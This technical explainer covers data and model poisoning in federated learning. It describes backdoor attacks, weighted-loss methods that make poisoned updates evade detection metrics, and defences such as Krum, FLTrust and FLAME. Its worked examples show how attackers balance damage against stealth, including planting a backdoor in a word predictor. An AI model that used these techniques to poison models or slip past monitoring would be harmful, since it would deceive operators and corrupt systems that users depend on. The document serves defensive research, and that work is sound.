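# The trade-off between damage and stealth in poisoning attacks on machine learning

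## Poisoning attacks, federated learning and what defences measure

Poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training to change how the model behaves. Some attackers want the model to make more mistakes in general, while others want it to work normally except on inputs they choose. Operators who worry about poisoning screen each contribution to the training, usually by computing a few numbers from it and looking for unusual values. Attackers respond by making their contributions look ordinary. This is supposed to reduce the damage they can do, and researchers have written a fair number of papers trying to establish by how much.

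Most of this literature concerns federated learning, in which many participants, called clients, each train a copy of a shared model on their own data and a server combines the results. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed the method at Google with phones in mind. The photos people take and the text they type are excellent training data, but the text includes passwords and private messages, so the data stay on the phone and the server receives only changes to the model. Google's Gboard keyboard uses federated learning to predict the next word, and Apple's Siri uses it for speech recognition. This privacy weakens security, because the server never sees the data and so cannot check that a client trained honestly.

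### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers, the parameters. Each client adjusts the parameters to fit its own data, taking many small steps that each reduce the model's error on a batch of examples. It then sends back its update, meaning the new parameters minus the old ones. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model:

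$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{n_k}{n}\, u_k$$

Here $G_t$ is the shared model in round $t$, $u_k$ is the update from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total over the $m$ clients in the round. This rule, called federated averaging, weights each update by $n_k/n$, so clients with more data have more influence. Because a client can misreport how much data it has, security researchers often give every client the same weight, $1/m$.

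A single client can reverse the averaged update. For example, a model might have one parameter and five equally weighted clients, four of which are honest and send 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. If the fifth also sent 1.0, the average would be 1.0. If it sent −9 instead, the sum would be 4 − 9 = −5 and the average would be −1.

The example generalises. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single bad participant can force any weighted average to any value. To make the average of five updates equal $U$, the attacker sends $5U$ minus the sum of the other four. The proof assumes the attacker can see the other updates, but where honest updates resemble one another, an attacker who guessed them would come close to the target.

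A value of −9 is easy to spot, however. Had the fifth client sent 0.8, nobody could have told it from an honest one, but the average would have been 0.96, so the attack would have done little damage. Real models have millions of parameters and train over many rounds, though, and Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, warn that a few bad machines sending only moderate values can still do significant harm.

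### Kinds of poisoning and how to score them

Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs with a chosen feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to an image, or something already in the scene. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that labels every car that has a racing stripe as a bird.

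Attacks also differ in what the attacker changes. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples on a client and lets the ordinary software compute the update. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) ran a small experiment with ten honest clients, each holding the images of one handwritten digit, and two attackers holding images of 1s labelled as 7s. The final model read 96.2% of 1s as 7s, while its accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. The attack succeeded so easily because the two attackers outnumbered the only honest client that held any 1s.

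In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the client's software and alters the training procedure or the update itself. This is much stronger than data poisoning because the attacker can send any update, not just one that training on some set of examples would produce. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 clients, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 hijacked clients to make the backdoor work half the time, compared with 400 clients when they used poisoned data alone.

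Researchers measure the outcome of an attack with two accuracies. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs the model gets right. Backdoor accuracy, which some papers call the attack success rate, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. An untargeted attacker wants to lower main-task accuracy, while a backdoor attacker wants to raise backdoor accuracy and leave main-task accuracy unchanged, since a visible drop would alert the operator.

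Two further quantities describe the attacker's effort. The poisoned-data share is the fraction of the attacker's own training samples that are poisoned, and the attacker share is the fraction of clients the attacker controls. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2023) reports results for different poisoned-data shares when 9 of 20 clients were hostile and no defence was running. A share of 10% gave a backdoor accuracy of 43%, and raising the share to 30% increased the accuracy to 62%, just above the 60% at which the paper counts a backdoor as successful.

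Backdoor accuracy often fluctuates from round to round, so a single measurement at the end of training can mislead. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, therefore average it over the last tenth of the rounds and report main-task accuracy next to it. In one setting on a dataset of purchase records, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients reached high backdoor accuracy, but main-task accuracy collapsed. Reporting only backdoor accuracy would have made the attack look like a clear success.

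### Two distances

The server cannot measure accuracy on triggered inputs because it does not know the trigger, but it can measure the updates it receives. A defence metric is a number computed from a contribution and used to judge it. The two most common are distances.

Take the updates $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (4, 3)$. The Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them:

$$\lVert a-b\rVert = \sqrt{(3-4)^2 + (4-3)^2} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

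The cosine distance depends only on the angle. It is one minus the cosine similarity, which divides the sum of the products of matching entries by the product of the two lengths:

$$1 - \frac{3\cdot 4 + 4\cdot 3}{5 \cdot 5} = 1 - 0.96 = 0.04$$

If the second client multiplies its update by ten, to (40, 30), to gain more influence over the average, the Euclidean distance rises to about 45 but the cosine distance stays at 0.04. A server that checks only angles would miss the change. Fung and colleagues still prefer the angle for their purpose, arguing that an attacker can freely change an update's length but cannot change its direction without weakening the attack. The lengths of honest updates also vary, for instance with the step size a client uses in training.

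Some defences measure how far a client's update is from the other clients' updates, some measure how far it is from an update the server has computed itself, and others compare the client's whole model with the shared one.

### Three families of defence

Krauß and Dmitrienko sort defences into three families. Filtering defences remove suspicious updates before the server combines the rest. The second family includes every client's update but limits its influence. In norm bounding, the simplest example, the server sets a maximum length for updates and shrinks any longer ones to that length. Robust averaging replaces the mean with a statistic that extreme values affect less, such as the median. Limiting influence and robust averaging both tend to lower main-task accuracy somewhat. Filtering can avoid that loss, but it may remove honest clients with unusual data and miss careful attackers. It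 also requires the server to see individual updates, which is impossible under secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals only their sum.

Four defences, or pairs of them, recur in the experiments.

- **Krum**, from Blanchard and colleagues, scores each update by adding up its squared Euclidean distances to its nearest neighbours, and the update with the lowest score becomes the result of the whole round. With $n$ clients of which at most $f$ are hostile, it counts the $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and its guarantee requires $2f+2<n$.
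- **Trimmed mean and median**, which Yin and colleagues analysed, treat each parameter separately. The trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, while the median takes the middle value.
- **FoolsGold**, from Fung and colleagues, cuts the weight of clients whose updates keep pointing in similar directions. It assumes that attackers working towards one goal resemble each other more than honest clients do.
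- **FLTrust**, which Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *FLTrust*, has the server collect a small clean dataset and compute an update of its own. The server rescales every client's update to the length of its own and weights it by cosine similarity, with a weight of zero for any that point away.

On the five numbers from earlier, Krum and the median both return 1.0. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values, returns 0.93. Norm bounding with a limit of 1.2 changes the −9 to −1.2 and returns 0.56, so the attacker still slows the model's progress but no longer reverses it. FoolsGold doesn't help here because it looks for attackers whose updates resemble each other, and this example has only one attacker.

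Harder tests give less clear-cut results. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 15 attacks against 17 defences. The table shows their average results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, across two training algorithms and both evenly and unevenly distributed data.

| Rule on the server | Main-task accuracy under untargeted attacks (%) | Attack success under backdoors and label flipping (%) |
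|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4 | 76.7 |
| Norm bounding | 77.9 | 75.6 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 29.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 69.2 |
| Median | 72.5 | 42.4 |
| FoolsGold | 70.3 | 47.9 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 18.8 |

Krum did slightly worse than no defence against untargeted poisoning, but it cut the success of the other attacks by more than half. Norm bounding showed the reverse pattern, so a defence can evidently stop one kind of poisoning and be nearly useless against the other. FLTrust did best against both kinds, but unlike the others, it has clean data to work from. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the gaps in main-task accuracy were narrower, and Krum did slightly better than plain averaging.

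### What the attacker knows and controls

Most experiments in this field use the same threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. The attacker fully controls some clients, including their data, their training and the updates they send, and can change any of these from round to round. It does not control the server or the honest clients. Krauß and Dmitrienko also assume that the attacker knows the code running on the server, including the defence, following the convention in computer security of not relying on a method's secrecy. An adaptive attacker uses that knowledge to shape its updates so that their metrics look normal.

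The other standard assumption is that most clients in each round are honest. Many defences need it because they define normal behaviour by the majority. FLTrust does not, because it uses the server's own data as its standard, and Cao and colleagues report that it held up on MNIST with 60% of clients hostile. FoolsGold sets no limit on the number of attackers, but it needs at least one honest client with examples of each class.

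Assuming an honest majority still allows very large attacker shares. Krauß and Dmitrienko's tests include 9 hostile clients out of 20, the most their assumption permits. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, consider such shares unrealistic for services with many users. To control a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations, an attacker would need 250 million phones. They put the plausible ceiling at 0.1% of clients for poisoned data and 0.01% for hijacked software, which is harder to arrange. With 0.01% of clients hijacked, the accuracy of plain averaging fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10, but it fell by ten points on another handwriting dataset.

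Chen and colleagues assume the attacker controls 1% to 10% of clients, and point out that random selection reduces the attacker's influence further. If the server draws 10 clients out of 100 each round, an attacker who wants at least four of them with 99% probability has to control 71. Results that assume 45% malicious clients are therefore best read as worst cases. However, 11 of the 14 federated-learning platforms they surveyed list no protection against poisoning, so in many real systems an attacker would have no defence to adapt to.

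When a defence is running, an adaptive attacker wants its update to do harm while keeping the defence's metrics normal, and it can train for both aims at once by giving each a weight. Krauß and Dmitrienko describe the purpose of a defence as preventing the attacker from fully achieving both, a situation they call the adversarial dilemma. This dilemma may not arise, because the changes needed to do harm might not affect the metrics, or might be no larger than the differences among honest clients with uneven data.

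## Why weighting damage against stealth forces a choice

Some work on ordinary training data, with no clients or rounds, also weighs damage against stealth. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who adds one or two false examples to the training data of a simple linear classifier. It starts from an attack published by Xiao and colleagues in 2015, which searches for the most damaging place to put a false example. The search trains a copy of the classifier, calculates which small move of the example would raise the classifier's error the most, makes that move and repeats.

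### A penalty for standing out

The search tends to push the example away from the real data until it reaches a boundary. Some features have a natural boundary, such as the maximum brightness of a pixel. But nothing limits how often a word can appear in an email, so the attacker has to choose a boundary there. If it lies well within the real data, the false example blends in but barely affects the classifier. An example allowed far outside the real data can do a lot of damage, but a simple check for outliers will probably find it.

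Frederickson and colleagues tried such checks on three real datasets: spam emails, credit applications and 1984 voting records from the US House of Representatives. For each dataset, they mixed two false examples with 40 real ones and ran four standard outlier detectors. Three of the four ranked the false examples as the most unusual every time.

Their solution was to subtract a penalty from the attacker's objective:

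$$W' = W - \phi\,\Lambda(x_c)$$

Here $x_c$ is the false example, $W$ is the damage it does, $\Lambda$ is how much it looks like an outlier, and $\phi$ is the weight on the outlier penalty. If $\phi$ is zero, this is the original attack. As $\phi$ grows, the best place for the example moves back towards the real data. Ideally $\Lambda$ would match the defender's detector, but attackers rarely know which detector that is, so they usually optimise against a substitute.

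Frederickson and colleagues considered two penalties. One depends on the distance from the false example to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. As the example moves, a different real example can become the $k$-th nearest, so the objective jumps and the search often gets stuck in a poor position. They left this penalty out of their experiments. The other is a hard limit, which is zero while the example stays within a chosen distance of its nearest neighbour and infinite beyond that. Their results therefore apply to an attacker who obeys a limit, rather than one who balances two weighted terms as in the equation.

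The main test used artificial data, with 50 clean points in two classes plus one false point. The defender's filter discarded any new point that was too far from its nearest neighbour. Without the filter, the false point, which made up less than 2% of the data, cut the classifier's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%, averaged over 50 repetitions. With the filter set to a distance of 1, 3 or 5, the attacker could only lower accuracy to 94.1%, 94.2% or 93.9%. Staying within the limit therefore reduced the damage by about three quarters, while exceeding it did no damage because the filter removed the point.

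The exact limit mattered surprisingly little. Frederickson and colleagues recommend a sensitive filter for this case, but a limit five times looser left the defender only 0.2 percentage points worse off. Clean data can also drift over time, and a filter with a tight limit will reject some of it.

On the three real datasets, the detectors almost never ranked the false examples as the most unusual when those examples had to stay within a distance of 1. This held even for detectors that the attacker had not optimised against. Loosening the limit generally raised the outlier scores. These tests did not report how much accuracy the classifier lost, so the evidence on damage comes only from the artificial data.

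### The weighted loss in federated learning

Bagdasaryan and colleagues built a similar trade-off into their attack on federated learning. According to Krauß, König and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, this became the most common way to define an adaptive attacker. The attacker trains its copy of the model to minimise

$$\text{Loss} = \alpha \cdot L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\cdot L_{\text{anomaly}}$$

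The task loss measures how badly the model does what the attacker wants, and the anomaly loss measures how unusual the model looks to the defence. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. An attacker who sets it near 1 mostly ignores detection, while one who sets it near 0 focuses almost entirely on avoiding detection.

This objective is the same kind as the one above, except that it is minimized instead of maximized. Krauß and colleagues point out that dividing it by $\alpha$ gives the task loss plus $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times the anomaly loss. That fraction corresponds to $\phi$. It equals 1 when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and about 2.3 when $\alpha$ is 0.3.

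The attacker trains on a mixture of correctly labelled examples and triggered ones, and mistakes on either kind raise the same task loss. As a result, $\alpha$ sets the balance between the attack and stealth but doesn't determine whether main-task accuracy or backdoor accuracy suffers. In one test by Krauß and Dmitrienko, 9 of 20 clients adapted to the Euclidean distance of honest models, with no defence running. Backdoor accuracy in the combined model reached 84%, but main-task accuracy fell from 63% before the round to 49% after it. An operator who tracked accuracy would probably have noticed the drop.

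After training with the weighted loss, Bagdasaryan and colleagues multiply the attacker's update by a factor before sending it, because averaging dilutes it. They call this method constrain-and-scale. Their simpler method, train-and-scale, has no anomaly loss. The attacker trains for the task alone and then scales the update to a length the server will accept. Krauß and colleagues swap the two names in their 2024 paper.

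In an appendix, Bagdasaryan and colleagues examined how $\alpha$ and the scaling factor affect one backdoor, which makes a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". They assumed a defence that measures the cosine similarity between each client's contribution and the previous shared model. Scaling makes the attacker stand out on this measure, so they used one minus the similarity as the anomaly loss. Constrain-and-scale achieved higher backdoor accuracy than train-and-scale while looking less unusual.

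So some of the apparent conflict between damage and stealth came from using a poor method, because an attacker using train-and-scale could have had more of both with a better one. The appendix plots the results but gives no numbers for particular values of $\alpha$, so it doesn't establish how much backdoor accuracy an attacker gives up for a given amount of stealth.

*PCDM* (2026) reports a similar conflict for an attack that lowers overall accuracy, using poisoned training images made with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, adding more noise to the diffusion process made the attack more damaging but also increased the Euclidean distance of the resulting updates. Changing the generator's training time and number of steps could make the attack stealthier but also weakened it.

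### An example with two parameters

A small example shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose a model has two parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and honest training would set both to zero. The attack works perfectly when $w_1 = 4$, whatever $w_2$ is, so the attack loss is $(w_1-4)^2$. The server's metric is the squared Euclidean distance from the honest model, $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The attacker minimises

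$$\alpha\,(w_1-4)^2 + (1-\alpha)\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

Moving $w_2$ away from zero raises the metric and does nothing for the attack, so the attacker leaves it at zero. To find the best $w_1$, set the derivative to zero:

$$2\alpha\,(w_1-4) + 2(1-\alpha)\,w_1 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_1 = 4\alpha$$

The attack loss is then $16(1-\alpha)^2$ and the metric is $16\alpha^2$.

| $\alpha$ | Best $w_1$ | Attack loss | Metric |
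|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 7.84 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.44 | 7.84 |

No weight $\alpha$ brings both numbers to zero. Changing it only moves the attacker along the line between the honest model and the ideal attack.

A filter makes the choice harsher. Suppose the server removes any update whose metric is above 4. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the attacker's update just passes. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it also passes but does less damage than it could have, and with $\alpha = 0.7$, the server removes it.

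Now suppose the metric is $w_2^2$. The attacker can make both the attack loss and the metric zero by choosing $w_1 = 4$ and $w_2 = 0$, and this is the best choice for every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1. The attack changes the model as much as before, but the attacker no longer has to choose between damage and stealth, because the attack doesn't need to change $w_2$, the only parameter the server measures.

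Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe a real metric with this weakness. A server could compare the directions of all the clients' updates to find an outlier. But in their word-prediction task, the honest updates were almost perpendicular to each other, and the attacker's update was also almost perpendicular to the rest, even after scaling.

### When the two aims conflict

Servers usually accept a range of values, so a precise definition of the adversarial dilemma needs a limit. Let $A(w)$ be the attack loss for a model with parameters $w$, let $M(w)$ be its metric, and let $\tau$ be the highest value the server accepts. The attacker faces a dilemma if

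$$\min_{w:\,M(w)\le\tau} A(w) \;>\; \min_{w} A(w)$$

The left side is the best attack that passes the check, and the right side is the best attack with no check. The difference between them is how much worse the attacker does because of the check. With the example's original metric, the attacker has a loss of 4 when the limit is 4, a loss of 1 when it is 9, and no loss when it is 16, so the dilemma disappears there.

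For the inequality to hold, the metric has to respond to the changes that the attack needs, which it didn't when it depended only on $w_2$. Even then, the attacker may have another way to get the same result. Suppose the attack works whenever the two parameters add up to 4, so that its loss is $(w_1+w_2-4)^2$, and the server measures $w_1^2$. Raising $w_1$ to 4 would be conspicuous, but the attacker can raise $w_2$ instead, which leaves the metric unchanged. The attacker faces a dilemma only if every way to fully succeed changes the metric. This condition is hard to meet in a neural network with millions of parameters, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that large models have enough spare capacity to learn a backdoor with little effect on their main task.

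The limit also has to be tight compared with the change that the attack requires. A server can tighten it only so far, because honest updates differ from each other too. The required change also varies between attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured how long an update had to be to plant different versions of the pasta backdoor. The version ending in "delicious" needed a length of 53.3. The rarer word "palatable" needed 89.5, and the more common "amazing" needed 37.3. Replacing "is" with "tastes" before "delicious" reduced the length to 26.7. A limit of 40 would therefore have created a dilemma for an attacker planting either of the first two backdoors, but not the other two.

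Results were similarly uneven across ten backdoor sentences tested with 5% of the clients hostile. For some sentences, the backdoored model was almost identical to the shared one. For others, the attacker couldn't reach full backdoor accuracy while staying close to the shared model, because averaging with the honest clients' models removed the backdoor. An attacker who doesn't mind which backdoor they plant can choose an easy one, so tests on a single difficult backdoor may make a defence look better than it is.

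Frederickson and colleagues also suggest that the dilemma should be sharper for models that are less sensitive to small changes in their training data, since the attacker has to use more extreme examples to do the same damage. This sounds plausible, but they support it with a conceptual diagram and a comparison of earlier studies, not an experiment of their own.

Even when the dilemma exists, it may weaken the attack very little, because the loss can rise a lot without changing the predicted label. Suppose a backdoored classifier gives a triggered picture of a car a 60% probability of being a bird. The usual training loss for that picture is $-\ln 0.6$, or about 0.51, compared with about 0.01 if the probability were 99%. The first loss is about fifty times higher, but the classifier labels the picture a bird in both cases. An attacker could accept a much higher task loss for the sake of stealth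 and still have a working backdoor, although a narrow margin is less likely to survive averaging.

### The Pareto front

When aims conflict, economists and engineers say that one outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all such outcomes. Moving from an outcome on the front to one that is better on one aim always means doing worse on another.

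In the two-parameter example, the point $(2, 1)$ has an attack loss of 4 and a metric of 5. The point $(2, 0)$ has the same attack loss and a metric of 4, so it dominates. The front consists of the points with $w_2 = 0$ and $w_1$ between 0 and 4, and along it the attack loss $A$ and the metric $M$ satisfy

$$\sqrt{A} + \sqrt{M} = 4$$

When the metric depends only on $w_2$, the front shrinks to a single outcome with both values at zero.

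Defenders also have a front. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) studies settings that honest clients use in training, such as step size and the number of passes over their data. The two aims are high main-task accuracy and low backdoor accuracy. The paper uses a slightly stricter definition of dominance, in which one configuration dominates another only if it is better on both aims. It searches for the front separately for each combination of attack and defence.

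An experiment can only find the best trade-off for the attack it uses, and a better attack may improve on it. For example, the outcomes of train-and-scale were not on the front when compared with those of constrain-and-scale. *POLAR* (2025) similarly argues that attacks that alter the whole model offer a poor trade-off, because only some layers matter much to a backdoor and changing the rest adds to the risk of detection. An earlier attack targeted the important layers but still changed too many of them in some rounds. *POLAR* therefore uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, to choose which layers to poison in each round. This choice is hard to make with an ordinary weighted loss, because a layer is either selected or not, so there is no gradient to follow.

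### What a fixed weight can miss

Even with a fixed attack method, a weighted loss may not find the best update that the server would accept. The simplest reason is that the attacker has to guess $\alpha$. Suppose the limit in the two-parameter example is 6.25. The best update that passes has $w_1 = 2.5$, which requires $\alpha = 0.625$. An attacker who tries only 0.5 and 0.7 gets one update that is weaker than it could be and one that the server rejects. Krauß and colleagues complain that researchers need many experiments to find a good value, with no guarantee of a satisfactory result even then. The search is harder if the losses are on very different scales, because one can dominate the other.

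More fundamentally, some good compromises are not the best choice for any value of $\alpha$. Suppose an attacker has three possible updates.

| Update | Attack loss | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0 | 10 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 |
| Honest-looking | 10 | 0 |

None of these updates dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. The weighted loss is $10(1-\alpha)$ for the strong update, $10\alpha$ for the honest-looking one and always 6 for the middle one. At least one of the first two losses is always 5 or less, so the attacker will never choose the middle update, whatever weight it uses. But if the server accepts metrics up to 7, the attacker should send the middle update, because the strong one would fail the check and the honest-looking one would do less damage.

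On a graph with the attack loss on one axis and the metric on the other, all the points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and changing $\alpha$ tilts that line. Minimising the total means sliding the line towards the origin for as long as it still touches a possible outcome. If the front bulges towards the origin everywhere, as in the two-parameter example, changing $\alpha$ can reach every point on it. If part of the front bends away from the origin, the line always last touches the front on one side or the other of that part. The middle update lies in such a part, so no value of $\alpha$ selects it.

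Dents are quite possible in real attacks. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so they don't form a single smooth bowl like the losses in the example. A backdoor can also emerge abruptly, because small changes to the model might achieve almost nothing until the attacker's label scores higher than the correct one, after which the backdoor works on most inputs. Minimizing a weighted loss would then tend to produce either almost no attack or almost the full attack, and an experimenter could easily conclude that nothing in between was available.

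Some search methods don't weight the objectives. The study of honest clients' settings used a grid search and an evolutionary algorithm, NSGA-II. NSGA-II keeps a varied population of candidates, combines and alters them, and prefers those that no other candidate dominates. Searching this way is practical for four training settings, but an attacker has to choose values for millions of parameters.

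Krauß and Dmitrienko tried a method that uses gradients to search directly for a Pareto-optimal model, but the resulting models were so inaccurate that they went back to a weighted sum. They suspect that the method needs some parameters to serve only one aim, whereas in poisoning every aim depends on the whole model. Such failures are weak evidence of a real dilemma, since they can result from a poor search as well as from conflicting aims. Krauß and colleagues later replaced the fixed weight with explicit limits on the metrics.

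## Filtering out strong attacks and drowning weak ones in noise

If an attacker weakens a poisoned update until it passes a filter, the update may still do some harm. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) presents a defence that adds further steps to erase these weaker attacks.

A poisoned update points in an unusual direction if the attacker trains hard on the backdoor, and it is unusually long if the attacker multiplies an ordinary-looking update to gain influence. A careful attacker can also produce an update that looks normal in both respects. FLAME therefore filters updates by direction, shortens long ones and adds random noise to the combined model.

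### The steps of FLAME

In FLAME, the server computes the cosine distance between every pair of contributions and passes the distances to HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and labels everything outside them as outliers. FLAME requires a group to contain more than half of the clients, so there can be only one, and the server discards the contributions outside it. This also removes some honest clients with unusual data.

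Auror, an older defence, sorts updates into two groups and discards the smaller one. An attacker can defeat this by having a few clients send random updates. The random updates form one group, and the poisoned updates end up in the other with the honest ones. FLAME avoids this because it can treat the random updates and the poisoned ones as separate outliers.

Next, the server applies norm bounding to the updates that passed, with the median length as the limit. If $\ell_i$ is the length of client $i$'s update $u_i$, the limit and the shortened update are

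$$S_t = \text{median}(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n), \qquad u_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S_t}{\ell_i}\right)$$

The median length is calculated from all the updates, including those the filter rejected. As long as most clients are honest, it lies between the lengths of the shortest and longest honest updates, whatever the attacker sends. A fixed limit works less well because honest updates get shorter as training progresses. In one of the paper's tests, a fixed limit of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy to zero. A limit of 10 let the backdoor reach 100% accuracy when the poisoned-data share was 35% or more.

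Finally, the server averages the shortened updates and adds a random number to every parameter of the new model. The numbers come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma = \lambda S_t$, where $\lambda$ is a constant the operator sets in advance.

Suppose five clients send these updates to a model with two parameters, and the attacker wants to raise the second one.

| Client | Update | Direction | Length |
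|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1.0, 0.1) | 6° | 1.00 |
| Honest | (0.9, −0.1) | −6° | 0.91 |
| Honest | (1.2, 0.0) | 0° | 1.20 |
| Poisoned A | (0.2, 1.0) | 79° | 1.02 |
| Poisoned B | (6.0, 1.0) | 9° | 6.08 |

The filter removes A because of its direction, but B passes. The median length is 1.02, so the server shrinks B to about (1.01, 0.17) and slightly shortens the longest honest update. The four remaining updates then average about (0.98, 0.04), compared with about (2.3, 0.25) without the length limit. The attacker has still moved the second parameter by 0.04, which the noise is meant to counteract.

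Nguyen and colleagues chose the cosine distance because it ignores scaling, but their published algorithm compares the clients' whole models instead of their updates. Each client's model is the shared model plus that client's update, so scaling the update changes the angle between models.

### What the noise bound proves

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for hiding whether a particular record was in a dataset. A randomised algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record and any set of outputs $O$,

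$$P[M(D_1) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D_2) \in O] + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the two datasets give nearly the same results. Nguyen and colleagues take one dataset to be clean and the other to be poisoned. If training gives nearly the same results on both, the poison cannot have had much effect, and they call the model backdoor-free. The standard formula for the noise this requires is

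$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

where $\Delta$, the sensitivity, is the most that changing one record can change the output.

The server cannot calculate the sensitivity because it never sees the data. To avoid this calculation, the proof first shows that adding independent noise to every client's model before averaging is equivalent to adding noise once to the average. It then assumes that a model's sensitivity grows with its size, and uses the median update length $S_t$ in place of the combined sensitivity. This gives $\sigma = \lambda S_t$, where $\lambda$ is the square root above divided by $\varepsilon$.

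The formula also explains why filtering first should reduce the noise needed. A linear model with parameter vector $w$ and input $x$ outputs $|w||x|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. A poisoned model can therefore give very different outputs only if its parameter vector has a different length or direction. Removing updates with unusual directions and shortening long ones lowers the sensitivity and proportionally reduces the noise required. Nguyen and colleagues prove this only for linear models. They rely on experiments for deep networks, and note that a proof is an open problem even when all the data are in one place.

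The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it defines "backdoor-free" in terms of privacy and so puts no limit on backdoor accuracy. The privacy it provides is also extremely weak. The paper sets $\varepsilon$ to 395 for network traffic, 3,705 for images and 4,191 for text. Since $e^{395}$ is about $10^{171}$, the inequality allows clean and poisoned training to give almost completely different results. The standard proof of the noise formula covers only $\varepsilon$ below 1.

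The noise is also small compared with the shift an attacker can cause within the length limit. With these settings, $\lambda$ is 0.01 for network traffic and 0.001 for images and text. Suppose a fifth of the updates that pass are poisoned and all push in the same direction at the maximum length. Together they move the average by $0.2\,S_t$ in that direction, while the noise typically moves it by $0.01\,S_t$ or less along it. Noise of this size cannot cancel the attack directly, but it affects every parameter. In the network-traffic model, with about 507,000 parameters, the noise's total length is about seven times that of a typical update. That might be enough to disrupt a fragile backdoor, but experiments are needed to find out.

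### How FLAME performed

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much noise was needed in a model that detects malware in smart-home traffic. The attacker controlled 40 of 100 clients. Main-task accuracy here is the share of normal traffic that the model labels normal, and backdoor accuracy is the share of the attacker's malware traffic that it also labels normal. Each cell gives backdoor accuracy, then main-task accuracy.

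| Noise $\sigma$ | Noise only (%) | With filtering (%) | With filtering and length limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 80.5 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.08 | 3.5 / 66.7 | 0 / 66.7 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.10 | 0 / 54.2 | 0 / 66.1 | 0 / 87.6 |

Noise alone removed the backdoor only at the highest level, where the model misclassified almost half of the normal traffic. With filtering and the length limit in place, a tenth of that noise was enough, and main-task accuracy stayed at 100%. However, that was the lowest noise level tested (0.01), so filtering and the length limit might have worked without any noise.

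FLAME cut backdoor accuracy to zero on all three main datasets against constrain-and-scale, the weighted-loss attack from Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Backdoor accuracy had been 100% for word prediction and network traffic, and 81.9% for CIFAR-10. Main-task accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points. On CIFAR-10, FLAME also cut backdoor accuracy from 93.8% to 3.2% for an attack that splits its trigger among clients, and from 42.8% to 4.0% for one that targets rare inputs, though main-task accuracy fell by five points in the second case. Under an untargeted attack, FLAME raised main-task accuracy from 46.7% to 91.3%.

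The filter missed many poisoned updates in these tests. On CIFAR-10, 20% of clients were malicious and about 14% of the updates the filter accepted were poisoned, yet the backdoor still failed.

Several attackers adapted to the filter. In one test, 40 hostile clients split into groups that planted up to eight different backdoors, so that their updates would not form one obvious cluster. In another, the attackers added random noise to their models, which changed the cosine distances without weakening the backdoor much. Backdoor accuracy under FLAME was zero in both tests.

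### How DeepSight looks for narrow training data

*DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) calls the choice that this kind of defence creates the "adversarial dilemma", and credits the idea to an earlier version of FLAME. It describes the dilemma mainly as a choice of what share of the data to poison. A high share produces a strong backdoor, but the filter removes the update because it differs noticeably from honest ones. If the attacker poisons a low share instead, the backdoor is weak and the honest updates dilute it. The attacker could multiply the weak update to compensate, but the length limit would then shrink it again.

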